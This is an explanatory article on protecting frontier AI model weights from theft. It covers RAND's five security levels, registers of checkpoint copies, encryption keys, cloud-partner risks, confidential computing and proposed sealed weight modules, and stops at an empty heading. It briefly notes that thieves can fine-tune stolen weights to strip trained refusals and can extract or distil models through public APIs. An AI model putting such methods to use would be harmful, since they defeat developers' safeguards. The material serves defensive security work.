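# Centralising AI model weights and limiting who can access them

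## What model weights are and why copies and access matter

A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and the finished weights hold most of what the developer paid for. Anyone who has them and knows how the model is structured can run it without the developer. Developers of the strongest models therefore try to keep copies of the weights in a few controlled systems, limit who can access them, and record what those people do.

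Much of the vocabulary for this practice comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. The study covers frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

### Weights, checkpoints and size

Developers save a model's weights many times during training and during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a narrower purpose. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Teams keep checkpoints so that they can resume a crashed run or compare versions. A late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the model the public eventually gets.

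In 2024, RAND estimated that the weights of frontier models took up terabytes, and expected them to grow. It took the estimate from an interview with the engineer George Hotz about OpenAI's GPT-4. The size of a model's weights is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes, so a model with one trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes. Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, shrinks the file but reduces the model's quality somewhat. At four bits per weight, the same model needs half a terabyte.

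The large size of model weights helps the defender, because large transfers are easier to notice and slow down. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second, but about six months at one megabit per second. An output limit slows theft by capping how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, lists such caps, which it calls egress bandwidth controls, in its report on its ASL-3 protections.

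### Why a theft cannot be undone

Producing weights costs far more than using them. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, on top of the cost of data and engineering. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). Besides computing power, a thief needs the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which they may be able to infer from the weights. The price per token perhaps understates a thief's costs a little, since they must first find enough chips to load the model, but that is a modest obstacle for a state or a rich criminal group.

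A company that offers a model over the internet can watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model, but these safeguards do not work on a copy running on someone else's machines. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND study, added in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a thief can also fine-tune a model to remove its trained refusals. The owner cannot take the weights back either. Files are easy to copy, so an owner who recovers one copy still does not know how many others exist.

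Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models appears. Nevo answered that it depends on the worry. In a race between countries, a stolen model loses value over time, though it might still give the thief years of advantage. If the worry is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, a better model elsewhere doesn't reduce the danger. But a theft adds less danger when anyone can download an equally capable model, and RAND's factors for deciding how well to guard a model include whether comparable capabilities are already available by other means.

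### Five settings in which people use weights

RAND distinguished five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research, internal deployment, public deployment and on-premises deployment. People need different things in each setting, and few need the weights file itself.

During training, software continually reads and rewrites the weights and saves checkpoints. The engineers in charge must be able to start the job, monitor it and restart it from a checkpoint. Permission to do this is separate from permission to copy the weights out of the system.

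Research is harder to restrict because researchers want to alter weights, compare checkpoints and examine what happens inside the network while it runs, often in ways that nobody planned for. RAND used "research" to mean work on large trained models, such as fine-tuning, and excluded experiments on small ones. RAND still thought that most uses do not require unrestricted read access to the full weights. It proposed "permitted interfaces", or more plainly restricted interfaces, which are software that lets people use the weights for a task but not read or copy them in full.

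In an internal deployment, the developer's own staff use the model, for instance to write code. In a public deployment, customers' programs send text to the model and receive text back through an application programming interface (API). Some customers also want to fine-tune the model or see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. None of these users needs access to the weights, but the developer's servers need it at all hours, while connected to the internet, and a busy service runs many copies at once. This limits how far a developer can isolate a commercial model.

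In an on-premises deployment, a separate organisation runs the model independently. The weights must go to that customer, and much of their protection then depends on the customer's security. Confidential computing could reduce this reliance by processing data inside a hardware-protected area of a chip, where the machine's operator cannot read it.

Security engineers have a general rule for such needs called least privilege, which is that each person or program gets only the permissions its task requires. Under this rule, across the five settings, a researcher can run an experiment and a customer can ask a question, but neither receives a copy of the weights file.

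### Attackers and the five security levels

How much protection model weights need depends on who is attacking. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation, and defined a security level (SL) for each. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same scale.

| Level | Attackers the level should stop | Rough upper bound of one operation |
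|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
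| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

An insider is a person with legitimate access to a developer's systems who misuses that access, or whose account an outsider has taken over. Insiders are in the same row as crime syndicates because RAND estimates that defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

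RAND based the levels on expert judgement. Its team interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, six government security specialists and two experts on insider threats. It also searched the literature and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these against real systems of some kind. The experts rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND then placed each defence in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it blocks, and adjusted these placements in further rounds of consultation.

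The scale is therefore more useful as a common language than as a guide to whether a particular company is safe. RAND itself said its lists of measures were not a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could significantly hinder the most capable states.

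RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that protecting a model connected to the internet from the strongest attackers was not feasible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for sites that only run finished models. Its designers believe such sites could be built today from proven technology. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so they recommend it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

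### Few systems, few people

In 2024 RAND named eight urgent priorities for frontier developers, two of which are the core of this practice. RAND said developers should move all copies of the weights to a limited number of access-controlled, monitored systems and reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights. It thought most of the eight priorities were feasible within about a year, and found that frontier developers had not yet implemented them comprehensively. The 2024 study is the final version of an interim report that RAND published in 2023.

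Model weights are only as secure as their least protected copy. If a developer guards its main store well but forgets a checkpoint on a poorly protected server, an attacker can take the checkpoint. RAND also treated centralisation as a precondition for many other measures, since a developer cannot log or restrict access to files it has lost track of, and therefore placed it early on its scale, at SL2. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND counted them among the biggest risks for a system at that level. Restricted interfaces and multi-party authorisation appear only at SL3, so a developer could gather its weights into a few well-run systems and still be exposed to its own employees.

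Nevo put the case about people as a piece of arithmetic in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris. Suppose 50 employees can read the full weights, and the head of the company is 98 per cent sure of each one. If each person's conduct is independent of the others', the chance that all 50 prove trustworthy is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36,

which leaves nearly a two-in-three chance of a leak. With ten employees the chance of a leak falls to about 18 per cent. The 98 per cent is Nevo's illustration and nobody's measurement, and a slightly different figure changes the result a good deal: at 99.9 per cent, 50 people carry a risk of about 5 per cent. What survives any choice of figure is that risk grows with every person added. The sum also assumes full read access, so a developer can lower the risk by changing what people are able to do as well as by removing names from the list.

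Anthropic's short post *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023) recommended "two-party control" for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. Under this design, nobody has standing access to critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a colleague, gives a business reason, and receives it for a limited time.

That procedure combines time-limited access with two-party authorisation. Time-limited access is permission that someone requests for a stated purpose and that expires automatically. Two-party authorisation means that one person's request takes effect only when a second person approves it. The post also calls this design multi-party authorisation, a wider term that covers one approver or several. Anthropic compared the arrangement to a vault that opens with two keys, argued that even young companies without large resources could adopt it,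 and said it was still in the process of adopting it itself. The other half of the practice, reducing the number of copies, comes from RAND, and the post does not propose it.

### What the practice leaves unprotected

Guarding copies makes sense only while the developer controls them all. Once a company has released a model's weights openly, RAND saw no further value in securing particular copies, and it left such models out of its study. The same company may release some models' weights and guard others. Meta released Llama 2 with widely available weights in July 2023, but also committed to giving access to its unreleased frontier weights only to staff "whose job function requires" it, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

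A model can also be imitated without access to a stored copy. In distillation, someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. In model extraction, someone tries to work out some or all of a model's parameters from its responses. Both can be done through the public API, so keeping track of every checkpoint does not prevent them. The relevant defences are in the public service itself, such as limits on the number of requests from one account. RAND included both attacks in its list of threats, but most of the experts considered the feasibility of these AI-specific attacks highly uncertain.

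Research ideas leak easily because they are small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Experts at their workshop said that some of the most important could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A rule that weights must stay on servers removes the risk of them leaking from laptops, but no such rule can work for something a researcher knows.

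The theft of a technique for developing models can be as serious as the theft of weights. Stolen weights give the thief one finished model, while a thief who steals a technique must still build the model but, with enough chips, data and skilled engineers, can apply the technique to every later model too. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language performance roughly every eight months, which suggests how valuable such techniques are. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation to protect them, so that few people know the whole of a method. They add this to weight security, partly because access to a model's weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make it.

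## Keeping a register of copies and storing them in few places

A developer that wants to keep its weights in a few places must first find every copy. Ordinary work on a model produces copies at nearly every step, and most people who make them have good reasons. The developer therefore needs a list of its copies, called a copy register here, and rules about where copies may be stored and who may approve new ones.

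### The life of a checkpoint

Suppose that during a training run, the software regularly saves checkpoints to storage near the training chips. When the run ends, the team continues with the best one. The others have little further use, but they stay on the disks until someone deletes them. RAND gave leftover checkpoints as an example of copies that a developer may keep by accident, without anyone knowing they exist.

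The chosen checkpoint then goes to researchers for fine-tuning, and they may copy it to their own servers. Each experiment saves more checkpoints. Unless the researchers use a method that stores only the changes, each one is a full set of weights with most of the original's abilities. Some copies are meant to be temporary, but the researcher moves on to other work and forgets to delete them.

Evaluation can add copies of the weights, because a team that runs the model on separate machines has to load them there. These machines often keep a local copy, called a cache, so they don't have to fetch terabytes again after every restart. Testers who send questions to the model through an interface don't need the weights.

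Before offering the model to customers, engineers may quantise it to reduce the cost of running it. The quantised version is a new, smaller file, so it is easier to steal than the original. Each group of servers then loads its own copy. Cloud providers and customers may also hold copies, which raises separate problems.

Backup software may copy any of these files and keep them long after someone has deleted the originals. Backups also tend to get less attention than the systems they protect. RAND cites Uber, which kept backups of user databases in a less secure environment that attackers then exploited.

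The last step is deletion, and a developer can delete only the copies it knows about. It also has to make sure the data is gone. RAND found that several companies had thrown away hard drives without properly destroying the data on them.

RAND's cases concern personal data and similar records rather than weights. In one, thieves stole a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee had records of 17.5 million people. The cases show that large organisations lose track of sensitive copies, but they don't show how often AI developers do. The size of weights offers some protection, though a half-terabyte quantised model would fit on an ordinary portable drive.

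### What the register has to contain

Two government-backed codes now call for something like a copy register. The European one is the safety and security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, it requires developers of unreleased models to keep a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store the weights. They must also prevent unauthorised copying to devices they don't manage, and protect weights in temporary storage, which would include caches. These duties last until the developer publicly releases the weights or securely deletes them, even if the model is no longer in use.

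The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and broader. It asks organisations to keep a comprehensive inventory of their AI assets, including how these connect to and depend on one another, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025). It also asks them to dispose of data securely at the end of a system's life, according to AGORA's short summary of the code, *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025).

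A separate RAND list of controls includes a centralised inventory of production models. A developer that took "production" literally would leave out abandoned checkpoints and research copies, the ones people are most likely to forget. The European rule is better suited to preventing theft because it covers the devices and locations that hold weights, whatever the weights are for.

Each entry should give the model version, the machine or site that holds the copy, the people who approved it, the key that decrypts it and its deletion date. The version can be hard to identify. Identical files have the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. But changing even one weight changes the hash, so the hash of a quantised or fine-tuned version doesn't show that it is related to the original.

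*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a framework in which developers sign a model's weights cryptographically and verify quantised versions. It is an individual's draft, not an adopted standard, and was due to expire on 2 October 2026. Such signatures could confirm that a registered copy matches its entry in the register. They would not reveal an unregistered copy, since a person making one in secret has no reason to sign it. A developer therefore also has to search its network for unregistered copies or prevent people from making them.

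### Why the least protected copy decides

Suppose a developer's main store meets SL4, but a forgotten checkpoint is on a server that meets only SL1. A lone professional hacker might be able to steal the checkpoint, so the model is no better protected than if the main store also met only SL1.

RAND calls centralisation a prerequisite for other controls because many of them work only on systems the developer knows about. At SL3, for example, the security team frequently compares the software that protects the weights with a trusted reference copy, since a difference may indicate a break-in. The team can do this for a handful of systems, but not for servers missing from its list.

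### Storage rules from SL1 to SL5

RAND's detailed lists of measures restrict storage more tightly at each level. Each level also includes the rules of the levels below it.

| Level | Where the weights may be | Keys and new copies |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mostly with standard cloud providers; the company trusts staff to keep sensitive data on its own systems | 128-bit encryption, on a best-effort basis |
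| SL2 | Only on servers with built-in access control, never on laptops | 256-bit encryption, with all keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | A small number of centrally managed locations, on dedicated machines | Several people, including a key executive, approve new full copies |
| SL4 | Protected setups physically separate from the outside world | Keys that protect weights in use stay inside the chip's protected area, where the technology allows |
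| SL5 | A completely isolated network or, for production, special devices that cannot output the weights | No way to recover a lost key |

RAND is inconsistent about which security level requires centralisation. Its summary of SL2 says it is critical to gather all copies of the weights into a limited number of monitored systems. But the detailed SL2 rules allow for "multiple untracked copies" on the internal network, for example where researchers have copied the weights to a separate server. The developer must apply the SL2 protections to every such copy, and must either block copies that break the rules or search for them regularly. The detailed rules do not require central management or stop employees from simply making another copy until SL3.

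A company that says it meets SL2 could therefore mean either of two quite different things. The looser version makes some sense because SL2 is not meant to stop insiders. Regular searches will find most copies left by careless colleagues, but an employee who wants to hide a copy can rename it, split it up or encrypt it. The SL3 rule is therefore the relevant one for a developer worried about its own staff.

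The dedicated machines at SL3 must not run less secure applications, and the developer must not share them with other organisations, as cloud customers commonly do. The same applies to machines that hold encryption keys. A developer that uses a cloud provider needs a part of the cloud reserved for sensitive data.

At SL4, a protected setup can be a single device or a whole data centre. If it is a data centre, the developer's own offices count as outside it. Engineers remove or disable any communication hardware the setup does not need, such as cameras, speakers and wireless modules. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet these requirements, though a more specialised service might.

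At SL5, RAND expected training, and at least the research that needs direct access to the weights, to take place on a network with no connection to the outside world. Several people would have to approve any removal of data, and no more than 50 gigabytes could leave each month. Customers cannot use a model on such a network, so for production RAND proposed adapting the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that normally stores cryptographic keys and uses them without revealing them. The adapted device would hold the weights, run or fine-tune the model, and be physically unable to output the weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device.

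A newer draft from the SL5 Task Force, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), does not cover serving models to the public. The task force is a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies. Its draft describes an isolated network for developing, training and internally using models. Within that network, even more restricted "weight enclaves" hold the systems that need direct access to the weights. The draft is meant for a developer whose models do much of its research, so that internal use is worth more than sales to customers. A company that depends on selling access to its best model would still need something like RAND's special device.

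### Approving a new copy

Developers sometimes have to make another full copy, for example when they open a data centre or duplicate a production model. Under RAND's SL3 rules, several people must approve the copying each time, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer. They approve a fixed number of copies in advance, and all of these must remain within the access control system, which monitors and records the copying. No more than 20 people should be able to make copies.

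Fixing the number of copies in advance makes the rule more practical. A single decision can presumably cover all the copies that a new group of servers needs, so engineers do not need an executive's approval every time a server restarts.

RAND's rule is less clear about files that are new versions rather than duplicates. Counting fine-tuned checkpoints as copies would require executives to approve files that training software saves all day, but excluding them would let a researcher avoid approval by training the model for a few more minutes. A sensible solution is for the software to save new versions only to approved locations and register them automatically, and for people to approve any move elsewhere.

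Developers have published less about their own practice on this point. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists restricted storage locations among its measures, but does not give the number of locations or explain who approves a new copy. Its two-party rule covers employees' access to weights, not the number of copies. Anthropic also said it was still working to reduce exceptions to its security controls. These exceptions matter because one exempt server can hold a complete copy of the weights.

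### Encryption and the people who hold the keys

Encryption at rest scrambles a stored file so that only someone with the right key can read it. It is the main protection for data on a stolen drive, a discarded disk or a misplaced backup. It protects a running model much less, because the chips ordinarily need the unscrambled weights to do their calculations. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, recommends encrypting weights as soon as training generates them and using hardware-based encryption once they are in storage.

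Encryption protects a file very little if the key is stored next to it. Under RAND's SL2 rules, the developer therefore keeps all keys in a key management system, which stores them securely and releases them only to people or programs that prove their identity. A thief then has to get the encrypted file from one system and the key from another. This helps less if the same administrators control both systems.

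Anyone who can get both the encrypted file and its key can read the weights, so a developer should count key holders among the people with access. If ten researchers are allowed to read a model's weights and five other employees can release its keys, 15 people could leak them. The count should also include administrators who can change the key system's rules, because they can give themselves permission.

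Experts told RAND that even well-defended organisations may give certain people, such as operations or legal staff, "break glass" access for emergencies or legal compliance. This can include access to all relevant encryption keys. RAND was particularly concerned about these people because their access bypasses many other defences, and because some of their departments are less technical and easier to attack. Requiring a second person's approval for emergency access would reduce the risk while keeping that access available.

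At SL5, RAND allows no emergency access. This closes a route for attackers, but if someone loses the password or security key, the data is gone for good, which can mean losing the model.

Developers can destroy every copy of a key to make all the files it encrypted unreadable, including old backups that nobody has found. This does not work on copies saved without encryption, so it cannot replace the register.

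### Whether one central store is a single point of failure

If all the weights are kept in one place, a fire, a faulty update or a ransomware attack could wipe out a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. This risk is a reason to keep a copy at a second well-protected site, but not to let copies multiply.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a developer keeps a full copy at each of *n* sites. Each year, each site has a probability *p* of a theft and a probability *q* of losing its copy, and events at one site do not affect the others. Then

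chance of a theft somewhere = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

chance of losing every copy = *q*ⁿ.

If both *p* and *q* are 1 per cent, a single site carries a 1 per cent risk of theft and a 1 per cent risk of loss. With two sites, the risk of theft rises to about 2 per cent, while the risk of losing every copy falls to 0.01 per cent. With ten sites, the risk of theft is nearly 10 per cent, but the risk of losing every copy is already so small with two or three sites that it can't fall much further. The 1 per cent figures are assumptions, but for any small probabilities, a second site greatly reduces the risk of total loss, and later sites mostly add opportunities for theft.

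RAND's rules permit separate copies for training, research and production at SL3, and several protected setups, each with its own copy, at SL4. But the backup has to meet the same standard as the main store, or thieves will target it instead, as happened at Uber.

The calculation also assumes that the sites fail independently, which is often untrue. A second site protects against a fire at the first, but if both share an administrator account, an attacker who takes over that account can steal or erase both copies. A shared key system creates the same problem, and under SL5's rule against key recovery, losing a shared key would make both copies useless. A developer that wants an independent backup should give each site its own keys and, as far as possible, its own administrators, even though this gives more people access.

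Another version of the objection is that a central store is a more attractive target, because one break-in could expose all of a developer's models. Keeping different models in separate setups limits that damage, but each extra copy of the same model gives an intruder another chance to steal it. RAND's main defence against a determined intruder is several independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It calls for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Reviewers test each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system.

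Separate sites still need a safe way to move weights between them. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, each weight enclave occupies a single facility, and any transfer too large for its output limit must be made on encrypted physical media. This works for backing up a finished model, which rarely changes, but training across sites would require chips to exchange large amounts of data continually. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under this rule, and they leave open whether any long-distance network connection could be made safe enough against the most capable states.

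## Copies held by cloud providers, customers and other partners

A developer that tracks every copy of its weights in its own systems can still depend on other companies' security, because many of the copies that serve customers run in data centres it does not own. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a proposal for hiding weights in rented hardware, names OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral among the companies that give up physical control of the machines running their models.

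Developers place copies of their weights with cloud providers mainly to meet demand, because they can rent chips from Amazon, Google or Microsoft much sooner than they can build their own data centres. Renting also puts copies close to customers, which shortens delays, and helps developers serve customers who need their data to stay in a particular country. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude through their clouds.

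According to Jain and colleagues, a finished model is more exposed than one still in training. Its weights stay the same and remain in the chips' memory for as long as the service runs, often in many places at once. Training usually takes place on a few purpose-built clusters under tighter control, and the weights change constantly.

A cloud company's level of control depends on its arrangement with the developer. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes two common arrangements. The developer may rent virtual machines, software-defined computers that run on shared hardware, and run its own service on them. Or the cloud company may run the service, as Amazon does with Bedrock and Google does with Vertex AI, which gives the cloud company more control over the software around the weights.

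### Who outside the developer can reach the weights

| Outsider | Where the access comes from | What can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud administrators | Tools that start, stop, duplicate and reconfigure rented machines | Technical barriers against the provider's own staff, approval rules, logs |
| Data-centre staff | Physical access to servers and cables | Guards, cameras, chips that protect data in use |
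| Hardware suppliers | The chips, their built-in software and often the keys that vouch for them | Vetting of suppliers, independent testing |
| On-premises customers | A full copy on machines they own and can open | Encryption that only approved software can undo, contracts |
| Governments | Legal power over companies and buildings in their territory | The location of the copies and of the keys |

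A cloud company's administrators can weaken a developer's control over its weights without reading them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that even if the company stops its staff from logging in to customers' machines, the staff may still have administration tools that can duplicate a machine or change its security policy. A duplicated machine could hold a copy of the weights that is missing from the developer's register.

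On-premises customers, such as an agency that runs a model at its own secure site, are harder to restrain because they can take the hardware apart. One of Mistral's models has already leaked through a customer. A government may be able to order a cloud company to hand over the files it stores. Encrypting the weights helps against such an order only if the cloud company does not hold the key.

### What Anthropic asks of its partners

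Anthropic requires the partners that host its ASL-3 models to have security controls equivalent to its own. ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, is a set of protections that it first applied to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Under these rules, partners must:

- use multi-factor authentication, so that a password alone is not enough to log in;
- give staff access according to their roles, and require approval for access to model deployments;
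- have several people review changes to code, and check that nobody has tampered with the software;
- keep the systems logically separate from others;
- guard against insiders and keep audit logs;
- hire testers to try to break in.

Large cloud companies probably do most of this already for any demanding customer. The separation rule is looser than RAND's SL3 rule, which requires dedicated machines, because logical separation can mean that software keeps customers apart on shared equipment. Anthropic's published list also doesn't limit the number of sites or copies, mention confidential computing, or describe how Anthropic checks that partners comply. Its contracts may be stricter, but they are private.

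Anthropic's list of supply chain threats includes attacks on cloud infrastructure providers, but the company has said less about the threat of a provider turning against its own customer.

### Whether Anthropic meets its own standard

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) models, including attempts by corporate espionage teams. Critics have argued that Anthropic probably breaks this promise by placing weights in ordinary cloud data centres.

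The critics point out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic as well as host its models. If a senior executive at one of these companies backed a theft, the company's team could have almost unlimited physical access to the servers and could alter the records of who had been there. The critics say a skilled team with that access could extract the weights, because ordinary servers offer little protection against their owner. They conclude that Anthropic would fail its own test, since it made no explicit exception for espionage teams at cloud companies.

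Few people on either side thought such a theft likely. One critic guessed there was about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Others thought this far too high, since executives could go to prison and the company could lose far more than it gained. These are good reasons for Anthropic to accept the risk, but they do not show that it kept its promise, which was about how well its defences would hold against such a team, however unlikely the attack.

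Anthropic's staff replied that ASL-3 protections apply in every environment, including the cloud. They also said that the policy excludes sophisticated insiders, and argued that people at partner companies can be insiders. One employee counted partner staff as sophisticated insiders only if they had authorised access to the weights, so in his view the standard still required protection against staff who had physical access but no authorisation. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

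The disagreement is mainly about what "access" means. Anthropic's policy defines sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights". If that includes physical access, and if partner staff count as insiders, the standard excludes many of the people the critics worry about. Under the employee's more demanding reading, Anthropic is responsible for stopping those people, which is possible only if the cloud companies' controls work against their own staff.

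Amazon designed its Nitro System, the technology under the machines it rents out, so that its operators have no means of getting into those machines, and it guarantees this in its service terms. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. This is good evidence that an individual administrator cannot get into a customer's machines. It is weaker evidence that a team able to open the servers with the company's backing could not, and it does not apply to Google or Microsoft.

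Outsiders cannot tell whether a cloud company could take Claude's weights, because they do not know which data centres hold them, who at each partner has authorised access, or which hardware protections are switched on. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that people outside a provider may struggle to verify its restrictions on operators. Critics have shown that Anthropic's policy was ambiguous on an important point, but not that a cloud company could take the weights. Anthropic could reduce the doubt by publishing an independent auditor's opinion on this question, which need not reveal how the defences work.

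### How confidential computing keeps the host out

Encryption at rest does not protect the weights while a chip is using them. Homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted data, is not yet practical for large models. Confidential computing instead decrypts the weights only inside the chip's protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE). According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the protection should hold even if an attacker controls the operating system.

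In a typical design, the process runs as follows:

1. The chip creates the TEE, blocks the operating system from reading its memory, and disables debugging tools that could reveal what happens inside.
2. As the software starts, the hardware computes hashes of it and signs them with a built-in key. The signed record is called an attestation.
3. The TEE generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and sends out the public key with the attestation.
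4. The developer compares the attestation with the software it approved. If they match, it encrypts the weights so that only the private key can unlock them.
5. The approved software decrypts the weights inside the TEE and runs the model. A customer's text goes in, and only the model's output comes out.

A common variant stores the key in a separate key management system, which releases it to the TEE after checking the attestation. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes such a design, in which the host can run a model but cannot read its weights. The variant is convenient, but if the cloud company runs the key system, the developer must again rely on its host.

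Large models add a complication because they run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are separate from a server's main processor. Some GPUs can create their own TEE and decrypt the weights inside it. In other designs, the main processor decrypts the weights in its TEE and encrypts them again for the GPU, so both chips have to be secure.

Confidential computing can also protect customers' prompts and the model's answers from the cloud company. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat this as a goal separate from protecting the weights, with its own design requirements. A service advertised as confidential AI may therefore leave the developer's weights unprotected.

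RAND calls for confidential computing at SL4, the level meant to stop leading state-sponsored groups. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, RAND sets three conditions for using it to protect weights:

- **Physical protection.** The TEE must resist physical attacks, since data-centre staff and on-premises customers can get at the hardware.
- **Keys.** The TEE must generate and store the key that encrypts the weights, so that nobody outside it has a copy.
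- **Code.** The developer must fix the code in advance, have it audited and sign it. An attestation identifies the program that is running but cannot show that the program is safe, so auditors have to check that it uses the weights only to run the model and does not leak them.

The variant with a separate key management system does not strictly meet the condition on keys. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping weights inside TEEs from the start of training, so that even the developer never has direct access to them. This would protect the weights from the developer's staff as well as its partners.

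### How ready the technology is

The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting weights. In mid-2024, RAND considered it feasible in the near term but "nascent and not production-ready".

Confidential computing is closer to everyday use than it was two years earlier, but *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap between demonstrations and production systems as substantial. Microsoft and OpenAI are working to bring the technology into production on Microsoft's cloud, and Amazon and Anthropic are doing the same on Amazon's. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance when Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society what the field should work on.

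Much of that gap concerns daily operations. Companies have to manage keys across large fleets of machines, monitor software they cannot look inside, and investigate incidents without seeing what the TEE contained. Chip makers lack a common standard for attestations, so a developer that uses several kinds of hardware has to check each kind differently. Most current projects protect only finished models, which leaves training and research exposed.

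RAND's study and the 2026 agenda agree, but they are not fully independent, because Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both. Lahav also co-founded Pattern Labs, which wrote the design guide with Anthropic. Gekker and colleagues disclose that the company, now called Irregular, sells security services to AI developers and could profit from some of the paper's recommendations.

Chip makers are more optimistic. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI*, the company's reference design for businesses now supports frontier models and isolates them from the people who run the infrastructure. NVIDIA is selling this technology, and it describes what customers can build without indicating how many have done so. Jain and colleagues believe most models still run without such protection, but they give no count.

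They attribute this partly to speed, citing research from 2024 and 2025 that puts the added delay at roughly 10 to 20 per cent. Another obstacle is that the largest services run on many machines, and a single unprotected machine is enough to defeat the protection. The largest protected group of NVIDIA GPUs fills one rack, so data that travels between racks is outside the protected group.

Another weakness is that the GPU controls who may read its memory but does not encrypt the contents, because decrypting the weights for every calculation would be too slow. Someone who got past the access controls by tampering with the hardware could therefore read the unencrypted weights. Jain and colleagues did not demonstrate this on a GPU with confidential computing switched on, so it is unclear how hard it would be. But current GPUs do not seem to fully meet RAND's condition on physical attacks. Confidential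 computing would seriously hinder a rogue cloud administrator, but it is much less certain to hinder the kind of company-backed team in the dispute over Anthropic.

### A sealed device for the weights

For SL5, RAND proposed adapting a hardware security module so that it could run a model but never output the weights. Gekker and colleagues developed the idea into a "secure weight module", which their participants ranked eighth in importance.

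Confidential computing depends on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in one can expose the weights. A proposed module would replace these components with a single sealed device that has no operating system and accepts only a few commands. It would store the weights in memory that can be written only once, and keep prompts, intermediate results and answers in a separate area. Fixed circuits would connect the two areas and prevent weights from crossing into the one for answers. A separate monitor would check that the chip performs only valid operations, and the device would erase its secrets if it detected an attempt to open it.

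Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that the most important protections in such a simple device work, which is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU with billions of transistors. But the restrictions would make the device unsuitable for most research.

The module would be hard to build. Existing hardware security modules contain fairly simple chips, while this one would need the power of a full GPU, and a model that takes up terabytes would need many modules working together. Current standards for tamper-resistant devices do not explicitly cover attacks by states, and Gekker and colleagues cite estimates that developing sufficient resistance would take 18 months to four years. They expect the complete module to be several years from production. They give less than 10 per cent as an example of an acceptable slowdown, but there is no finished device on which to measure the actual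 figure.

Even a perfect module would not stop distillation, because customers still need the model's answers. The designers suggest reducing what each answer reveals, for example by withholding the model's reasoning or the full list of probabilities for the next word. Some customers would then lose useful features, and Gekker and colleagues regard the problem as unsolved for many uses.

### Scrambling weights in GPU memory

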